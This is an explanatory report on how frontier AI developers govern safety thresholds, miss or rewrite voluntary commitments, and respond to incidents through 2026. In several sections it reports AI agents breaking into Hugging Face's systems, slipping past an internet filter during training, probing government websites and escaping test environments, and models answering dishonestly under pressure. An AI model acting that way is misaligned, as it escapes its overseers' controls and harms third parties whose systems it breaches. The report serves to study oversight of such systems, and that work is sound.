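1. The company defines a capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the wording, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The board can refuse a change, but the trust can only advise.
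2. Anthropic's own specialists test the models and draft a risk assessment. Other staff comment on weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Staff can object in their comments, and outside reviewers, when there are any, can publish their disagreement.
4. The company applies the safeguards. The officer oversees this work and has to make sure it gets enough resources. Employees who think a safeguard is missing can report it as a violation.
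5. The officer approves the development or release of the model, and the chief executive and the officer have the last word on any plans that follow from the risk assessment. They then send their decision to the board and the trust.

In its policy, Anthropic writes that "we" determine whether a threshold has been reached, without naming a person or committee. In practice the chief executive and the officer seem to decide, since they approve the risk assessment and the officer also settles questions of interpretation.

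The board and the trust have a stronger role when a major part of Anthropic's argument for going ahead is that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create. Both bodies must then explicitly approve the risk report.

This procedure applies to risk reports, which Anthropic doesn't publish with every model. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require the analysis to go through the same sequence of comments and approvals.

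### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ways. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, so a Critical finding can interrupt research even on a model that OpenAI doesn't plan to release.

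OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so some of this may change.

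Google DeepMind has been less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it planned to set "alert thresholds" that a model would reach before it had a dangerous capability. The company would then assess how close the model was to that capability and write a response plan for internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, to review and approve. Google has since revised the framework, so these details may not apply to recent releases.

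| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares a threshold reached? | In practice, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, subject to Leadership | The company, with outside experts if needed |
| Who may approve an exception? | The board and the trust, if the case depends heavily on competitors' risks; no general procedure for other exceptions | Leadership, which can accept the remaining risk | No named person, though the company may follow the framework only if others adopt similar rules |
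| Who may amend the policy? | The board, in consultation with the trust | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | No named person or body |
| How do staff report violations? | To the officer, another executive or, in some cases, a director | Through the company's general policy on raising concerns | No procedure in the framework |

All three companies allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

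Anthropic has the most detailed rules for how staff report possible violations. Employees can report anonymously, and they can send the report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, they must be able to send it to a board member. The board gets a summary of the reports every quarter, including those the company could not substantiate. In March 2026 Anthropic also announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate its safety policy.

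Complaints from employees may be the most useful internal check, because employees can see things that a director reading a finished report can't. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report. But Anthropic itself investigates each complaint and decides whether it is justified. Even when it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it has to tell only the board and can choose whether to tell the public.

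### How independent the internal checks are

The Responsible Scaling Officer and the members of OpenAI's advisory group work for the companies whose products they assess. They may be sincere, and they know the models much better than most outsiders do. But a long delay could cost their employers a lot of money, and they need the chief executive's cooperation to do their jobs.

Anthropic's trust is further removed from the business. The company's *S-1/A-1*, the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 for its planned stock market listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will form a majority of the board. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

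The trust can't veto an ordinary release. Its main power is to replace directors, who could then overrule or replace the chief executive. That would be a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model's test results, and it would probably take longer than the launch decision.

After the listing, a company controlled by Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. The trust's directors are elected separately. But Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI companies closely, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

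The trust therefore protects against a chief executive who wants to ignore safety while most of the company objects. It offers less protection if the founders and staff all want to go ahead, which is also when employees are least likely to report a problem.

### Anthropic declares a threshold met

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI that speeds up the development of more AI. The worry is that dangerous abilities of many kinds could then arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. The company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three parts:

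- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

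Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year.

Anthropic came close to this threshold several times before declaring it met. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that ruling this out was getting harder. METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report from that month and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility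 that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one, a difference probably too small for anyone to measure in AI progress. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

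The company's position then changed within two weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus and warns that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and a separate assessment of acceleration at Anthropic |
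| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 states, with some uncertainty, that this model does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic amends the prospectus again and declares the threshold met |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card was about one model, whereas Anthropic based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, a company that waits for benchmark results learns about an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. Letting expectations count gives the company time to prepare.

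Expectations are also harder to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

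Some outsiders thought the declaration was late. Four days before it, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had seen only the public version of its assessment.

### What the declaration triggered

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do five things:

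- It will carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-funded attackers.
- It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.
- It will systematically test its models' behaviour and tendencies, partly by examining their internal workings.
- Its internal testers will become better at getting around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses.
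- It will publish risk reports on the progress of this work, and at least one outside expert will review them.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, long before the declaration. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met its internal testing goal on 6 October, almost three months early, although that goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027 whether or not the company has met the threshold. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what the declaration meant and would report further.

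The policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole. For example, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't.

The declaration could have stronger effects if Anthropic also decides that a particular model crosses the threshold. Such a model counts as "highly capable", and any risk report covering it must go through a full outside review if the public version is significantly redacted. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would have to delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic is unlikely to have such evidence while several companies release models of similar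 strength.

It isn't clear whether a declaration about expected progress makes any existing model "highly capable". The system card suggests it doesn't, at least for Mythos 5.2. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls of this kind, so the company decides both whether it has met the threshold and how far the consequences extend.

### The incentive not to declare

If reaching a threshold requires an expensive safeguard, the company saves money by concluding that it hasn't reached the threshold. This can affect the result without anyone lying, because when the evidence is ambiguous, the company can ask for another test or choose the more reassuring interpretation.

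A simple example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million. If the model really has crossed the threshold, operating without the safeguard causes an expected $10 billion of harm, of which the company itself would bear $500 million through lawsuits and lost customers. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A company that counts only its own losses adds the safeguard when

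p × $500 million > $100 million,

or when p is above 20 percent. If it counted everyone's losses, it would act whenever p was above 1 percent. Between 1 and 20 percent, the company gains by waiting and everyone else loses.

Anthropic's record partly fits this pattern. METR found Anthropic's February argument too weak and thought the company's public August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic also revised the definition of the threshold in April and July, as it was approaching that threshold. But a company that was honestly uncertain would have much the same record, and METR's researchers mostly leaned towards Anthropic's conclusion about July.

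Anthropic also had reasons to declare the threshold met. Faster research is good news for investors, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a business plan built around AI that improves AI. A company selling shares also takes a legal risk if it hides something important from buyers. These pressures wouldn't apply to most other thresholds. For example, announcing that a chatbot could help people make biological weapons wouldn't attract many investors.

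### How the companies answer

A developer can act before it has conclusive evidence that a model has crossed a risk threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding tests. That December, it planned on the assumption that new models could pose a High risk, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg news item (Coulton, 2025). Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. This approach works well when the precaution places little burden on the company, but a company is much less likely to accept a six-month delay.

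Anthropic also responded by reducing the consequences of reaching its thresholds. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause, and an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

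That argument has some force, and the change probably made it easier to be honest about the threshold. In the example above, the company would add the safeguard at a probability of 1 percent if it cost $5 million instead of $100 million. But a cheaper safeguard may also prevent less harm. Anthropic could declare its threshold met in November partly because the declaration committed it to little beyond what it was already doing.

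Anthropic writes that the best solution would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. A company would then have less to gain from interpreting its own test results favourably, and its competitors would face the same requirements.

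## What happens when a Western developer misses a safety commitment

A Western developer that misses a voluntary safety commitment usually argues that the commitment didn't apply and keeps its model on the market. In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, critics sometimes got a company to publish an overdue document, but they didn't clearly stop or delay a release. The main counterexample is OpenAI, which halted much of its own training twice in 2026 after its AI agents got past their restrictions.

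### What 16 companies promised the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have internal and external testers attack their models, to protect the weights from theft, and to report publicly on capabilities and safety, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept these promises.

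Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from public documents whether companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then searched for evidence of each indicator in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

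The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 percent, but their scores for individual companies work out to 17.) Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them.

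The 53 percent reflects public evidence that companies kept their promises, not the share of promises they kept. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well and still score zero because it has good reasons not to describe how.

The scores can also be too high. Companies that make no image or audio models got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Security of model weights accounts for three of the 30 indicators, compared with seven for public reporting, so a company could show no protection of its weights and still score 90 percent.

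Many of the commitments were also too vague to break. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had to decide for themselves what "advancing privacy" requires. Promises with a date or a number are easier to judge, and they account for most of the clearest misses.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Two disputes in spring 2025 were about the promise to publish safety reports. In one, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a safety report, calling it its most intelligent model. After journalists and AI policy researchers noticed, Google said the release was experimental. It published a short model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks after the launch. In August, dozens of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international commitments. Google replied that it had kept them, and the model stayed available throughout the dispute.

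OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and didn't plan to write one, because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. In May it published some of the model's safety results on a web page, and this model also stayed on the market.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise to the White House with GPT-4.1 depends on what "current industry frontier" means. The companies that signed in July 2023 limited their commitments to models more powerful overall than that frontier, and the text named GPT-4 as an example of it. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covered GPT-4.1, which was better than GPT-4. If it means the day of release, the promise probably didn't cover GPT-4.1, because OpenAI already had stronger models. The second reading helps Google less, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of public rankings when it came out.

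Neither case shows that a company skipped its tests, because a late report can describe tests finished before launch. But in the meantime, users and outside researchers couldn't see the results.

### The Seoul deadline

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised world leaders they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI (2025), which already had a framework, published a report on its own progress a few days before the Paris summit.

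Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft that February, but it was largely placeholders. The more complete version came in August, six months late, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Other signatories did worse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies from only twelve developers, so at least four of the 16 signatories are missing, including the Chinese developer Zhipu. The promise set no penalty for missing the deadline.

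In its August framework, xAI set an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which gave dishonest answers 71.9 percent of the time. xAI responded that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a bigger risk with coding models, because they often act on their own.

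xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a dishonesty rate of 49 percent, just inside the 50 percent limit. xAI may have worked on the model until it met the limit, in which case the promise improved a product. It may also have trained the model for this particular test, or the result may have been a coincidence. In any case, because the limit was a number, anyone could see that the earlier rate of 71.9 percent exceeded it. A promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low" would have given readers no figure to compare that rate with.

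### Two disputes from February 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" for hacking ability. Critics read the Preparedness Framework as requiring every such model to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged many pages later that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

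OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous. No outside body could settle the question before the launch, so OpenAI's reading prevailed.

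The other dispute concerned Google's 12 February update to Gemini 3 Deep Think. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance", and The Midas Project asked where the evaluations for this update were. A Google spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had confirmed the model's safety with further tests.

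The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the public used the new model for seven days while Google was citing an evaluation of its predecessor. The further tests may have been thorough, but Google described them only after the Midas Project had asked twice, and the public had no results to examine.

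### Why companies dispute the rule

In all of these disputes, the company argued about the scope of its promise. Google called one release experimental and said another was an older model. OpenAI said one model wasn't at the frontier and that the rule for another was unclear. xAI made an exception for coding. Some of these arguments are reasonable, because nobody can write a policy that anticipates every product. But the companies interpreted rules they had written themselves, and each interpretation allowed the release to go ahead.

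Reputation may encourage this. By finding a narrower reading of its commitment, a company can say that it kept its word and avoid the damaging headlines that come with admitting a breach. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, described a similar effect. Gallagher reports Karnofsky as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Companies can also remove an inconvenient promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

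These cases don't show how often developers break their promises, because the Midas Project looks for violations and nobody keeps a comparable list of promises that companies kept.

### OpenAI stops its own training

OpenAI behaved very differently after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. It immediately stopped research work in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume.

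OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to OpenAI's research. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the post.

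| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and the first restrictions on research follow |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its upcoming model Astra may have reached the Critical level for hacking |
| 18 August | It announces the two-week training pause and new monitoring rules |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra is at the Critical level |
| 20 September | An agent in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI stops the run |
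| 26 September | The Associated Press reports a pause in the training of OpenAI's latest models |
| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 22 October | Outside evaluators report new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system |

The August measures are the best example of a developer keeping a difficult promise. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards during development, as its framework requires for a Critical model, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the suspicion three weeks after it arose and called for stronger safeguards before release.

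The September pause began after an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter on its internet traffic and reached a public chatbot service. In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't get online and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls".

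OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to extend the pause to just hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted less than a week.

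OpenAI may also have missed one of its new commitments during the incident. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring caught the breach, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for much longer than 30 minutes. If this is right, OpenAI broke a rule about a month after announcing it, and then responded far more strictly than the rule required.

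### What OpenAI changed after the pause

OpenAI now bars its frontier models from the live internet during training, and the job stops automatically if monitoring flags that a model has reached it. Research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The September run was already supposed to be offline, so the main improvement is in enforcement. The 35-second limit starts at the halt order, so it helps only if monitoring detects the escape.

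During the pause, OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, with the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, as a long-term aspiration.

OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and no outsider had a say in that decision. It restarted on 1 October and described the new arrangements in a blog post on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and another evaluation group, Redwood Research, had reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story. OpenAI may have fixed the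 gap that caused the pause, but its confidence in October did not prove that the system was secure.

### Pressure without law

When no law enforces a commitment, outsiders can punish a developer through bad publicity, and staff, customers and investors can leave. The cases above are partial evidence of how well each kind of pressure works.

Public criticism has mostly led developers to publish documents. Google published its model card and described extra tests for Deep Think after people asked questions. These were real gains, but they came after the launch. In September, OpenAI faced pressure from lawmakers and the press. It had just disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, and Condon reports that the pause came within hours of that disclosure. Pressure may have influenced the decision, but the security gap was reason enough.

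Resignations attract more attention than most criticism because the person leaving has worked inside the company. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the team writing OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

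There is no sign that either resignation changed a release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about two months after Coxon left. OpenAI introduced stricter procedures that autumn, but it had begun work on them in August. A resignation can also make the next problem harder to spot, because the company loses someone willing to object.

None of the cases shows customers leaving a developer over a missed promise. Customers may even have more reason to complain when a developer keeps one. The August pause, for example, affected training but not existing services, so its main effect on customers was to delay new models, as the technology site tbreak explained to readers in the United Arab Emirates.

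Investors can push a developer to keep its safety commitments or to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when OpenAI announced its first pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company preparing to go public wants to avoid both a scandal and falling behind. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, argued in 2024 that the investors and computing providers behind very expensive training runs won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. OpenAI's pauses count somewhat against that prediction, though they were short.

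Astra's release is the only one in these cases that a developer clearly delayed over safety. OpenAI itself decided to delay it because of the model's hacking ability and the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The companies' case

The companies can reply that these examples understate how much reputation and staff pressure constrain them. If a manager cancels a launch because the safety team would object or resign, journalists have nothing to report. Outsiders therefore see broken promises much more often than they see releases that a promise prevented. Developers also depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, and many of these researchers care about safety.

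OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 supports this argument, since a company that cared only about its next launch would probably have done and disclosed less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities were getting ahead of safety, and it did so at a high cost. It also disclosed much that it could have tried to hide. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

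According to tbreak, Gina Neff, who heads a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but wanted to see the details and the follow-through.

Reputational pressure probably works best when someone outside the company can see the harm. Hugging Face knew about its security breach, and US agencies could check their own websites. The public couldn't see anything comparable when OpenAI left out a disputed safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex. Few people will read page 29 of a system card, but a company that ignored a hacked business partner would look reckless.

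Similar events also led to different decisions at different companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had escaped test environments too. Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its most capable models didn't need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic may have been right, since its incidents and safeguards weren't identical to OpenAI's. But reputation didn't give either company a definite standard for when to stop.

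OpenAI has proposed shared limits at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. It doesn't want to rely on self-restraint alone, arguing that a company that holds back by itself can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

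## How safety commitments are rewritten, and how to tell

A Western developer can rewrite its voluntary safety policy whenever it wants, and an outsider with both versions can see what changed. The company's summary of the changes is less reliable, because the company may describe a change as minor or leave it out. Several of the most important revisions came within weeks of a model release or test result that the old wording could have affected.

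### How a change reaches the public

Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy. The company has to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog at the back. It doesn't have to give advance notice or ask for comments, so outsiders may first see a rule on the day it starts to apply.

The policy only requires Anthropic to keep the current version on its website, but the company's updates page links to all nine versions since 2023. For five of the eight revisions, it also links to a redline, a copy with the changes marked. Versions 2.0 and 3.0, the large rewrites for which readers would most need a redline, don't have one, and neither does version 2.1.

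OpenAI announced its April 2025 revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and listed the key changes at the back of the document. Its separate framework for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a section on how the company updates and approves that framework.

In an announced revision, the company describes the change in the summary that most readers see. Sometimes the summary omits a change that appears in a changelog or redline, so only people who open those files learn about it. In a silent deletion, the company removes a commitment without mentioning it anywhere, and only someone who has the old text can tell. These categories describe how openly a company discloses a change, and a change in any of them can be drastic or trivial.

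Three of Anthropic's revisions show why the full text matters. They involve its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are increasingly strict sets of safeguards. ASL-3 includes filters against misuse for weapons and security against theft of a model's weights.

| Revision | Old wording | New wording | Where Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, planning for ASL-4 | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | A commitment to "reconsidering the whole list of Capability Thresholds whenever we upgrade our safeguards" | In the changelog, but not in the summary on its website |
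| May 2025, ASL-3 security | Excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" | On its website, as a "minor revision", and in the changelog |
| February 2026, pausing | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the strictest safeguards | In the policy's introduction and in press interviews |

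### Narrowing ASL-3 security in May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard lists the kinds of attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude more of its employees from that list. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, and declared that it met the standard.

The size of the change depends on how many people count as "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers employees with any access to systems that process model weights. Outsiders don't know how many employees have such access. If it is only a few engineers, the exception is small, but if it is most of the technical staff, the standard no longer requires protection against most of the people best placed to steal a model.

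Anthropic gave two reasons. It thought ASL-3 biological and chemical risks came mainly from many people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through jailbreaks (tricks that get around the safeguards) than through theft of the model's weights. For automated AI research, it was mostly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

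Critics replied that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely. Outside hackers could also break into an employee's account and use that person's access, so a company that can't stop its own engineers from stealing a model may have trouble stopping criminals too.

The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic had met the old standard before changing it. The company may have found that its security fell short and lowered the standard to match, or it may have complied throughout, for example by using temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Comparing the two texts can't settle this, because they don't show what security the company had in place before 14 May.

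In Anthropic's favour, it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining that the model needed it. It also disclosed the change on its website and published a redline. But readers couldn't check whether the change was "minor" without knowing how many employees the exception covered.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define each safety level before its models reached the level below it. The purpose was to set the rules early, because a company that waits until a powerful model is almost ready knows which rules would delay the launch and has a reason to choose easier ones.

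Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. The summary on its website described the revised policy as "minor updates". It mentioned a new threshold for weapons, the split of the AI research threshold into two levels, and a new commitment to reconsider thresholds when safeguards change, but it didn't mention that the promise had been dropped.

In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous abilities don't naturally come in separate levels. This is reasonable, since a model could be excellent at hacking and still poor at biology. But a reader who relied on the website's summary would have learned only about the replacement.

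Anthropic partly disputed that it had failed to keep its original promise, pointing out that its policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4 when Opus 4 came out. But the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is getting close to a threshold, and the policy didn't include these in comparable detail. Anthropic therefore kept part of the promise. It had removed the rest from its policy seven weeks earlier, so it didn't break the policy then in force.

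### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

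Williams and Freund's comparison shows that the cuts affected future safeguards and left existing ones in place. For example, Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights, but moved this to the industry recommendations.

Anthropic also replaced an AI research threshold that it had been struggling to show its models had not crossed. The old threshold was a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it adopted a new threshold that required AI to double the pace of progress, a criterion that had previously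 defined the next level up.

A model that could replace junior researchers without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic had replaced a specific requirement for a safety argument with a weaker requirement. The practical effect may have been small, because the company had separately promised to publish sabotage reports on models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it had just published one on Opus 4.6.

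Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks or mentioned hacking, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Of Anthropic's changes, this is the closest to a silent deletion, because the changelog only calls the version a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to an announcement.

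### The argument for dropping the pause

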